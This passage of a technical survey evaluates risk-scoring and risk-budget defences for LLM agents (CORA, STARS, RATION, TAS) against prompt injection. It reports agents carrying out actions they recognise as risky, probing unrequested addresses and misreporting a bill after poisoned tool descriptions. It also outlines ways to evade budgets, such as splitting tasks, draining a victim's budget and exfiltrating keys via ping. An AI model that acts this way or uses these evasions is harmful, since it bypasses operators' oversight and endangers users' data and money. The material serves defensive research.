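| Scheme | What it scores | Main assumption | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy Multi-Level Security | One person's access to information | Damage multiplied by probability | Existing classifications for value, guesses for probability |
| Agent Control Protocol | One request, given the agent's history | Points for damage and suspicion add up | Example values that operators can change |
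| KYA | An agent's design | Capabilities add up, and dangerous pairs multiply | Published guidance, the developer's own attack tests and expert judgement |
| Trust-to-risk ratio | One action | High trust offsets high risk | Assigned by hand in the case studies |

None of the four schemes has coefficients based on how often actions with a given score caused harm. Quadri calls such calibration the most important future work, and Shi and colleagues intend their framework as a way to organise research. The schemes are reasonable starting points for deciding which actions deserve attention, but a score of 50 in any of them has no known relation to a rate of harm.

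### Comparing the expected loss with the cost of asking

An expected loss has the advantage that an operator can compare it with other costs. Let one unit be the cost of interrupting an employee to confirm an action. Suppose the email to the vendor could cost 100 units if hostile content has shaped it, and an internal draft could cost 5. With a distrust of 0.0595, the expected losses are

- outside email: 0.0595 × 100 = 5.95 units
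- internal draft: 0.0595 × 5 ≈ 0.30 units

If a confirmation would prevent the loss, it is worth its cost for the email but not for the draft. In general, the system should ask when

probability × cost of harm > cost of asking.

Asking therefore becomes worthwhile at a probability of 1/100, or 1%, for the email and 1/5, or 20%, for the draft. These break-even points show how accurate the distrust weight of 0.0595 has to be. The email decision is right unless the weight is about six times too high, and the draft decision is right unless the weight is more than three times too low.

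The table shows what happens if the true probability is ten times lower or higher. Errors that large are realistic, since treating a detector's score as a probability can give an estimate that is off by a factor of twenty when attacks are rare.

| True probability | Outside email | Internal draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00595 | 0.60 units: proceed | 0.03 units: proceed |
| 0.0595 | 5.95 units: ask | 0.30 units: proceed |
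| 0.595 | 59.5 units: ask | 2.98 units: ask |

A tenfold error in either direction makes one of the two original decisions wrong. If the true probability is 0.00595, the system gives up 1 unit to avoid a loss of 0.60, wasting 0.40 units per email. If it is 0.595, the system lets through drafts that lose 2.98 units each, when asking would have limited the loss to 1. Both mistakes are fairly small because each action is near its break-even point, but they add up if the assistant writes hundreds of drafts. A tenfold error in the estimated size of the harm has the same effect, and operators have usually measured that even less carefully.

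Distrust is also only a stand-in for the probability of harm. A hostile page may fail to influence the assistant, and the assistant may leak data without any attack. Suppose 30% of hostile inputs succeed, and there is also a 2% chance that the assistant attaches the whole spreadsheet by mistake. The expected loss is then about

0.0595 × 0.3 × 100 + 0.02 × 100 ≈ 3.8 units,

and accidents account for more than half of it. A system that looked only at distrust would miss that part.

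### When asking does not help

The calculation so far assumes that the employee always makes the right choice. The user studies in the section on human review suggest otherwise. If the email is worth 20 units to the company when it is safe, the expected cost of asking is

1 + (share of unsafe emails approved × 5.95) + (share of safe emails refused × 0.9405 × 20).

The table compares the options using results from the best approval screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues and from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. The comparison is based on the assumption that Anthropic's testers approve every safe email.

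| Decision | Unsafe emails approved | Safe emails refused | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send without asking | 100% | 0% | 5.95 |
| Ask, with the best screen | 24.2% | 14.2% | 5.11 |
| Ask, with reviewers like Anthropic's testers | 86.4% | 0% | 6.14 |
| Refuse | 0% | 100% | 18.81 |

Asking for approval is slightly better than sending the email unchecked if the screen is good, but worse if reviewers approve almost everything. The rates come from different tasks, so they are only a rough guide, but they show that a high score does not by itself justify another prompt.

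Reducing the harm the action can do is often better. If ordinary code fills a fixed message with the tier number and sends it to the address in the employee's request, the worst a hostile page can do is make the company ask about the wrong tier. If the loss from that mistake is 10 units, the expected loss falls to about 0.6 and the email can go without a question, even though its distrust is still 0.0595.

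### CORA: choosing a cut-off from data

A system can also learn the risk of actions from examples. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. Before each action, a model called the Guardian takes the user's original goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and outputs a risk score from 0 to 1. Actions that score below a cut-off run automatically. For the rest, another model recommends asking the user, having the agent reconsider, or stopping.

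The cut-off comes from conformal risk control, which is related to the method that Sightline uses to limit missed flows. An operator chooses a limit α and collects n labelled actions. The system then uses the highest cut-off for which

(harmful actions at or below the cut-off + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 labelled actions and a limit of 1%, at most nine harmful ones may fall at or below the cut-off. If future actions resemble the labelled ones, the average rate of harmful actions that run automatically will be at most 1%.

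Feng and colleagues explain this as a promise that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the system stops. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, CORA runs 200 of them, and ten of those are harmful. CORA meets the 1% limit even though 5% of the actions it ran were harmful. The limit also means little if harm is rare, because a system that runs every action meets it when only 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful.

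The limit also counts every harmful action equally, whether the agent changes a ringtone or empties a bank account. The same mathematics can limit the average harm instead, if somebody gives each labelled action a harm score and sets a maximum.

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on Phone-Harm, a set of 150 harmful and 150 harmless human-written phone tasks. The table compares results on the harmful tasks for CORA and for the phone agent AutoGLM running without protection.

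| Measure | AutoGLM | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Tasks handled correctly | 44.4% | 79.8% |
| F1 for intervening when needed | 39.6% | 85.3% |
| Unnecessary interventions | 1.6% | 19.2% |

CORA was much better at recognising when to intervene, but its harm rate was no lower. In separate tests of CORA's parts, the researchers used a limit of 5%, which an agent with AutoGLM's harm rate would meet without protection. Almost all the unnecessary interventions occurred on the harmful tasks, and the rate on harmless ones was only 0.4%. Unprotected GPT-5 had a harm rate of 0.4% but handled only 37.5% of the harmful tasks correctly.

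On 20 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, AutoGLM completed six alone and eight with CORA. Feng and colleagues suggest that the second model helps the agent correct its mistakes, but a difference of two tasks could be due to chance.

### STARS: choosing what to review first

If reviewers have time for only a tenth of an agent's actions, the system has to put the most dangerous ones first. Scores that rank the actions correctly are enough for this, even if they are not true probabilities. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranks calls to "skills", which are tools that users install for an agent.

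STARS combines two scores. A static score measures what the skill can do in general, based on its permissions, description and origin. A contextual score measures the danger of this particular call. It considers the user's request, how sensitive the arguments are, whether earlier tool results came from trustworthy sources, what the agent has already done, and whether untrusted data is reaching a dangerous sink. STARS rescales both and takes a weighted average:

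risk = w × static score + (1 − w) × contextual score.

A tool that runs commands has the same static score whether it lists files or sends passwords to an outside address. The contextual score can differ between these two actions, and it is the only score in this section with an explicit term for untrusted data reaching a sink.

Zhang and colleagues tested the ranking on 450 calls involving prompt injection, a kind of attack they had left out of the training data. They measured average precision, which is high when dangerous calls appear near the top of the list.

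| Ranking | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Best static method | 0.380 |
| Contextual score | 0.405 |
| Combined score | 0.439 |

These gains are smaller than they look, because a random order would score up to about 0.36. Only calls labelled "block" could count as high-risk, and 164 of the 450 calls had that label. The best static method was barely better than chance on these attacks, and the combined score was moderately better. The contextual information helped less on familiar kinds of attack.

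Zhang and colleagues calculated the target risks from labels and rules, not from observed harm. The "allow", "escalate" or "block" label counted for 65% of each target, and a rule-based estimate based on the attack type, context and permissions counted for 35%. STARS uses some of the same evidence, so part of its success may come from matching how they built the targets.

The contextual score had a calibration error of 0.289 on the held-out attacks, and the combined score was less well calibrated. With errors this large, neither score can be used as a probability in the expected-loss rule, where the email's break-even point is 1%. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using STARS to order reviews alongside static checks, not to replace those checks.

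### Agents that know the risk and act anyway

An agent's own judgement is not a reliable substitute for these scores. *Language Model Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that agents may recognise that an action is risky and carry it out anyway. The browser tests in the section on first weights showed a similar gap between recognition and action for prompt injections.

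The system can still use the model's knowledge of risk by calling the same model a second time to score the proposed action, then applying the cut-off in ordinary code. Adding "consider the risks" to the agent's own instructions leaves the final choice with the agent that failed.

### Rules that no score can override

Some actions should be impossible whatever their score. Suppose an agent proposes an email containing the company's master password, and that leaking the password would cause a loss of a million units. If the system estimates the probability of harm at 0.0000005, the expected loss is 0.5 units and the system sends the email without asking anyone. Nobody could check such an estimate, because supporting it would take about six million similar emails without a leak, by the rule of thumb for zero failures. An attacker could also look for ways to lower the estimate, since any finite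 loss becomes acceptable at a low enough probability.

A weakness of point scores and ratios is that a good mark on one factor can make up for a bad one on another. A fixed rule, such as "never send a password outside the company", allows no such trade-off, so the system should check it before calculating a score. Passing the check should not improve the action's score.

Some scoring formulas need a fixed rule outside the score to work correctly. In Fuzzy Multi-Level Security, a file whose level *o* is above the limit *m* makes m − o negative. The temptation index then becomes negative too, and the calculated probability of a leak falls almost to zero for the most sensitive files. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by requiring every file's level to be below *m*.

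The Agent Control Protocol also applies some rules regardless of a request's risk score. It refuses every request from an agent at autonomy level 0, and it temporarily blocks an agent after three refusals within ten minutes. In the demonstration with the weather tool, the genuine $50 transfer was the third request refused, so the protocol locked the agent for five minutes. An attacker may therefore be able to stop such an agent from working even if they cannot steal money through it.

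KYA lets customers make its scoring weights and thresholds stricter than the defaults, but not more lenient. This prevents a local administrator from removing a safeguard under pressure, but a default that is too strict stays in place until the developer changes it.

A prohibition works best if code can test it from an action's arguments and labels. Code can test "Pay only accounts in the supplier records", provided the agent cannot edit the records, but a language model would have to interpret "Do nothing harmful" each time. A prohibition also depends on accurate labels and a sensible scope. "No salary data may leave the company" would stop even the email with the price tier, unless the payroll manager added an exception.

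Fixed permissions need more care than fixed prohibitions because an overly broad permission may go unnoticed, while somebody will probably complain about a ban that blocks useful work. For example, Claude Code treated `ping` as harmless, and an attacker used it to send out secret keys.

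## Risk budgets that span a whole task

Forty actions can each pass every check and still add up to a task that nobody would have approved. Suppose each action has a 2% chance of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harm is then

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55.

A risk budget limits the total risk of a task. If the system adds up the actions' probabilities of harm and stops the task when the sum reaches 0.2, the agent can take only ten actions that each have a 2% chance of harm, and the chance of at least one harm is about 18%. As with distrust weights, the sum is an upper limit on the true chance of at least one harm if the individual estimates are right.

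A budget is useful alongside the expected-loss rule because harm can grow faster than the number of actions. If harms simply added up, a budget would add little, since forty actions that are each worth their risk would also be worth it together. Du and colleagues give the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service it is allowed to restart. One restart is routine, but repeated restarts keep the service offline. An attacker can also split a £20,000 payment into a thousand payments of £20, each too small to trigger a question.

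The right budget per task depends on how many tasks will use it. If a company runs 10,000 tasks a year and each uses up a budget of 0.2, it can expect about 2,000 harms. A company that would accept two harms a year could allow an average of only 0.0002 per task, a hundredth of the risk of a single 2% action. Errors in the risk scores also add up over a task. If each action is scored at 2% but the true chance of harm is 10%, a budget of 0.2 still allows ten actions, and the chance of at least one harm is 65%.

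### The JASON report

The idea of rationing risk owes much to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. According to The Washington Times (2004), the Pentagon's research office had asked the group to review the system for classifying information. JASON found the system so rigid that military staff often bypassed it, for example by giving documents too low a classification so they could carry them between meetings. Images from Predator drones were unclassified, and troops improvised ways to protect them.

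JASON wanted decisions to depend on the chance that a particular transaction would compromise information, as well as on how much damage its disclosure could do. It compared showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen ("soft access") with giving the same person a paper copy ("hard access"), which is riskier. The group also complained that the existing system had no way to adjust the balance between security and operational needs.

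J. William Leonard, who ran the government's Information Security Oversight Office, broadly agreed with the criticism. But he pointed out that the rules allow agencies to classify certain information but don't require them to, so some of the rigidity may have come from the agencies' own guidance.

Once each access has a risk score, an organisation can limit the total risk. An IBM patent application by Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2011), *Risk Adaptive Information Flow Based Access Control*, describes a system that sets an organisation's overall risk tolerance and divides it among users. Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007), in *Trading in Risk*, proposed using markets to improve access control. *MarketNet* describes a related system in which resource owners set prices and give clients budgets, which puts a measurable limit on what an attacker can do.

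Few organisations adopted risk-based access control. Du and colleagues suggest that ordinary permissions may have worked well enough for people, who act fairly slowly and can face punishment for misuse. Agents act much faster, and punishment does not deter them. Adoption was probably also held back because nobody knew how large a budget should be. The published version of the market proposal, *Trading in risk* (2008), lists deciding where to take risk, and how much, among the core open problems.

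### RATION: limits from the request and from past runs

Du and colleagues built RATION to apply the idea to agents. It works as follows:

1. A language model sorts past requests into categories, such as scheduling or payments. For each category, RATION lists the tools that past runs used.
2. It also sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact somebody, and the number of tokens. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs without attacks, the level that about 95% of those runs did not exceed.
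3. When a new request arrives, a model picks its category and extracts any limits the user stated, such as a recipient, a maximum payment or a maximum number of emails.
4. Ordinary code checks each proposed tool call. It blocks a call that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool that is not on the list.
5. If a call would exceed a threshold, the code holds it and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half, and the agent may propose the call again.

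When an agent exceeds a threshold, the code reminds it of the limit and raises the threshold by half. If the threshold for calls that change data is ten, the code interrupts the agent at the 11th call and raises the threshold to 15. Later interruptions raise it to 22.5, 33.75 and about 51, so an agent that keeps making calls can reach forty after four reminders. A request that fits no category gets access to every tool and the highest thresholds of any category.

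RATION counts calls and tokens but does not trace data, so it does not add up the risk weights that inputs carry. In the salary example, RATION could limit the assistant to one email to the vendor's address, but that email could still contain the whole staff list. RATION also sets no limits on values that the agent finds during a task. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, RATION has no rule against using that number.

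Du and colleagues tested RATION on the same four sets of attacks and with the same models as MELON and AttriGuard, the two defences that run the agent twice. Each cell again gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack. The table includes CaMeL, Google DeepMind's label-tracking system, for comparison.

| Test set | No defence | CaMeL | RATION |
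|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% / 80.7% | 28.4% / 68.7% | 16.5% / 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% / 68.3% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 1.4% / 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% / 86.0% | 0.2% / 42.5% | 0.0% / 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% / 77.8% | 19.0% / 44.8% | 0.0% / 80.0% |

RATION stopped most attacks and let the agent do nearly all its ordinary work, but about one attack in six still succeeded on DTap. The past runs came from the same benchmarks as the test tasks, although never from the test tasks themselves. When the researchers replaced past requests with artificial ones, attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed only 48% of ordinary ASB tasks instead of 80%. A company without good records of past work could have the same problem.

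### How much of the protection comes from counting

Du and colleagues also added RATION's controls one at a time. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded after each addition.

| Controls in use | DTap, telecom tasks | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Stated limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also stated limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also the list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
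| Also thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the limits on single actions, which are not budgets. The two cumulative controls, stated totals and thresholds, account for about a third of the improvement on AgentDyn and 7% on the telecom tasks. The thresholds made no difference to attacks on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn, they reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. The order in which the controls were added affects how much of the improvement is credited to each, since a threshold cannot stop an attack that an earlier control has already stopped.

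Counting seems most useful when an agent keeps trying after something goes wrong. In one test without an attacker, the user asked for information from a web address that returned a "not found" error. The unprotected agent then did something unsafe in 83% of runs, mostly by probing other addresses the user had not asked for. RATION reduced this to zero, and the best of the six other defences reduced it to 25%. But the test had only 12 tasks, and the address in the request could have served as a stated limit, so the result does not isolate the effect of counting.

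An attack that needs no extra calls adds nothing for the budget to count. In one case, an attacker added a false billing rule to a tool's description. The agent looked up the right customer's bill, which was $75.89, but told the user it was $80. Attackers who knew how RATION worked and could revise their text succeeded in up to 15.7% of the telecom cases, always by changing tool descriptions. The rate fell to 1.2% when the system restored the original descriptions before each run.

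### Average losses and rare disasters

A budget can limit the average loss or the loss in the worst outcomes. Suppose an agent places orders, and having a clerk check each one costs 2 units. Without the check, one order in 100 goes badly wrong and costs 100 units.

| Policy | Average loss | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Check every order | 2 | 2 |
| Check none | 1 | 20 |

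The worst 5% of unchecked orders includes the 1% that lose 100 units and another 4% that lose nothing, so their average loss is 0.01 × 100 / 0.05 = 20 units. This average measures tail risk, the risk of rare but severe outcomes. A limit of 10 units on the average loss across all orders would permit both policies, but the same limit on the average loss in the worst 5% would permit only the check.

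Neither measure suits every company. A large firm that places thousands of orders can absorb a loss of 100 units and would save money by skipping the check. A small firm that would go bankrupt from one such loss should pay for the check. The result also depends on how much of the tail the measure includes. If it covers the worst 10% instead of the worst 5%, the figure for unchecked orders falls from 20 to 10.

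### Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, use a tail measure in a system called TAS. Each task has one budget of 20 points, which all its steps share. When the agent chooses an action, TAS generates 200 possible outputs for it and gives each a cost. It sorts the costs from lowest to highest, c₁ to c₂₀₀, and takes a weighted average of the top 11:

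tail cost = w₁₉₀c₁₉₀ + … + w₂₀₀c₂₀₀,

where the weights *w* add up to 1 and rise with the cost. If the tail cost is below the remaining budget, the action goes ahead and TAS subtracts its cost. If the two are equal, the action goes ahead and the task then ends. If the tail cost is higher, TAS rejects the action and has the agent choose another. After several failures, three in the paper's example, it ends the task with a safe reply.

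TAS scores each action's risk partly by rules that Pan and colleagues set by hand. An action starts at 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 points, depending on whether the rules class it as low, medium, high or critical risk. TAS multiplies this by 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending and 2.2 for anything irreversible. Outside recipients and personal data raise the score. A language model, GPT-5 mini, also rates the risk, and TAS combines its rating with the rule-based score.

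The rules alone give some odd results. Reading an ordinary internal file uses 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points, so fifty harmless reads use up the whole 20-point budget. A tool called "send_email" matches two words on the list of danger signs, which makes it critical. Even an email to a colleague would use at least 12 × 1.8 = 21.6 points, more than the entire budget. Agents with TAS completed ordinary tasks in the tests, so the model's rating presumably lowers some of these scores. But nobody has checked how 20 points relates to a real loss.

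TAS checks an action for personal details and outside addresses, but it does not carry labels from a source to later steps. If the agent reworded a salary as a price tier, the price tier would not keep the salary's sensitivity weight.

Sampling can also miss rare failures. If an action goes wrong once in a thousand times, 200 samples will miss the failure 82% of the time. A step can also pass the check and then use far more points than the budget allows. If ten of the top 11 samples use 14 points each and the other uses 60, their average is only about 18.

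### What the TAS tests found

The table gives the share of ASB attacks that succeeded, averaged over four models. The other defences in this comparison mostly change the wording or order of the agent's prompt.

| Attack | No defence | Best other defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| Backdoor in the agent's planning | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

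TAS reduced all three rates without lowering the average share of ordinary tasks completed, but it still let through almost half of the direct injections. RATION stopped every attack in its own ASB test, but that test used a different model and one type of indirect injection, so the results are not directly comparable. TAS needed 2.34 times as much computation as the unprotected agent, mostly for the samples.

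On AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, TAS cut attack success from 47.5% to 3.9%. For this test, Pan and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 36.7% and a false-negative rate of 3.9%, which is the same figure as the attack success rate. They define the false-positive rate as the share of harmless cases that a defence wrongly flags as risky, but 36.7% is exactly the share of tasks that the agent did not complete. On the same measure, the unprotected agent has a false-positive rate of 43.3%, even though it flags nothing. The reported rate therefore mixes false alarms with ordinary failures, and the true false-alarm rate is unknown.

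Pan and colleagues also removed parts of TAS to see what each contributed. Without the budget, direct injection attacks on Llama 3 70B succeeded 87.75% of the time, the same rate as with no defence. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence for sharing one budget across steps. But TAS has nothing to enforce without a budget, so the test does not show whether a shared budget works better than a separate limit on each step.

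The evidence for the rising weights is also hard to interpret. With the paper's settings, the highest of the 11 costs gets only about 5% more weight than the lowest, so the tail cost is almost a plain average. Yet when Pan and colleagues removed the weights, the success rate of direct injection on GPT-4o rose from 40% to 67.5%. A change of a few percent in the weights is unlikely to have such a large effect, and the altered version may have differed in some other way.

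### Splitting a task to get a fresh budget

Neither the RATION paper nor the TAS paper measures how well a budget holds up against an attacker who targets it, but some weaknesses follow from the design. The easiest to exploit is that the budget resets with each task. Forty actions that together exceed a budget of 0.2 fit when split into four tasks of ten, each with its own budget. A hostile page might cause an agent to schedule a job for tomorrow, start a helper agent or save a note that a later session will act on. If each of these counts as a new task, each begins with a full budget.

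One reply is to count everything a task starts against the original budget, even if it runs later. Another is to attach budgets to things an attacker cannot easily multiply, such as an employee, a bank account or a secret. If the salary spreadsheet has its own limit in bits, twenty yes/no answers use at most 20 bits of it, whether they come from one task or from twenty. To enforce that limit, the system needs stored lineage showing which outputs drew on the spreadsheet.

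An agent can also put many actions into one call, so a call counter records a script of forty commands as a single call. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can check less when a tool accepts free-form commands. A cautious system could deduct from the budget the risk of the most harmful thing the script has permission to do, or run the script in a sandbox and deduct the risk of each effect it tries to have outside the sandbox.

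### Using up somebody else's budget

An attacker who only wants to stop useful work can use up the victim's risk budget. Under the hand-set rules in TAS, a page that led an agent to read fifty harmless files could exhaust all 20 points. This is especially disruptive because the action the user cares about, such as sending the finished email, often comes last.

The system can reserve part of the budget for actions the user named in the request and give each outside source a small budget of its own. When the vendor's page has used up its share, the agent stops acting on that page's content but can still send the message to Dana. This requires labels or influence estimates that connect actions to sources, so an attacker may try to make an action look like the user's idea. If the budget runs out, the agent could continue the task with read-only work until somebody responds.

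Counting refused actions towards the budget would make this attack easier. RATION does not count blocked or held calls towards its totals, although it does count the tokens the agent uses to reconsider. An attacker can therefore keep trying without using up the call limits. A separate limit on refusals for each source would restrict repeated attempts without locking the user out.

### Sharing a budget among agents

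Five agents that each have a risk budget of 0.2 can together take fifty actions that each carry a 2% risk, which gives a 64% chance of at least one harm. A single budget of 0.2 for all five keeps the chance at about 18%, but the agents then need a shared record of how much they have used. If only 0.02 is left and all five check the record at the same moment, all five may take another 2% action. The system therefore has to reserve part of the budget for an action before it starts, and release that part if the action does not run.

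If agents share one risk budget, a busy or hijacked agent can use it all. Dividing the budget equally prevents this but allows each agent only two actions at 2% risk each. A compromise is to guarantee each agent a small share and keep the rest in reserve. A market could direct the reserve to the agents with the most urgent work, but a hijacked agent would bid any amount because it would be spending somebody else's allowance.

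### Who may refill a budget

Refilling a risk budget means accepting more risk, so, as with lowering a weight, the decision should belong to whoever is responsible for the loss and never to the agent. RATION comes close to letting the agent decide, because it raises a threshold by half each time the agent reaches it, whether or not the agent had a good reason. Du and colleagues designed that rule for tests in which nobody was available to ask, and they expect a deployed system to consult the user.

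Because people approve most requests they see, a refill should add a small, fixed amount instead of restoring the full budget. The request should list the actions and sources that used up the budget, so the person can see if a single web page accounted for most of it.

Automatic refills need a limit too. If a budget of 0.2 resets every morning, a patient attacker can take ten risky actions a day, or fifty in a working week, and reach the same 64% chance of harm as five agents with separate budgets. A weekly limit of 0.4 on top of the daily one would stop the attacker after twenty actions, when the chance of harm is about 33%.
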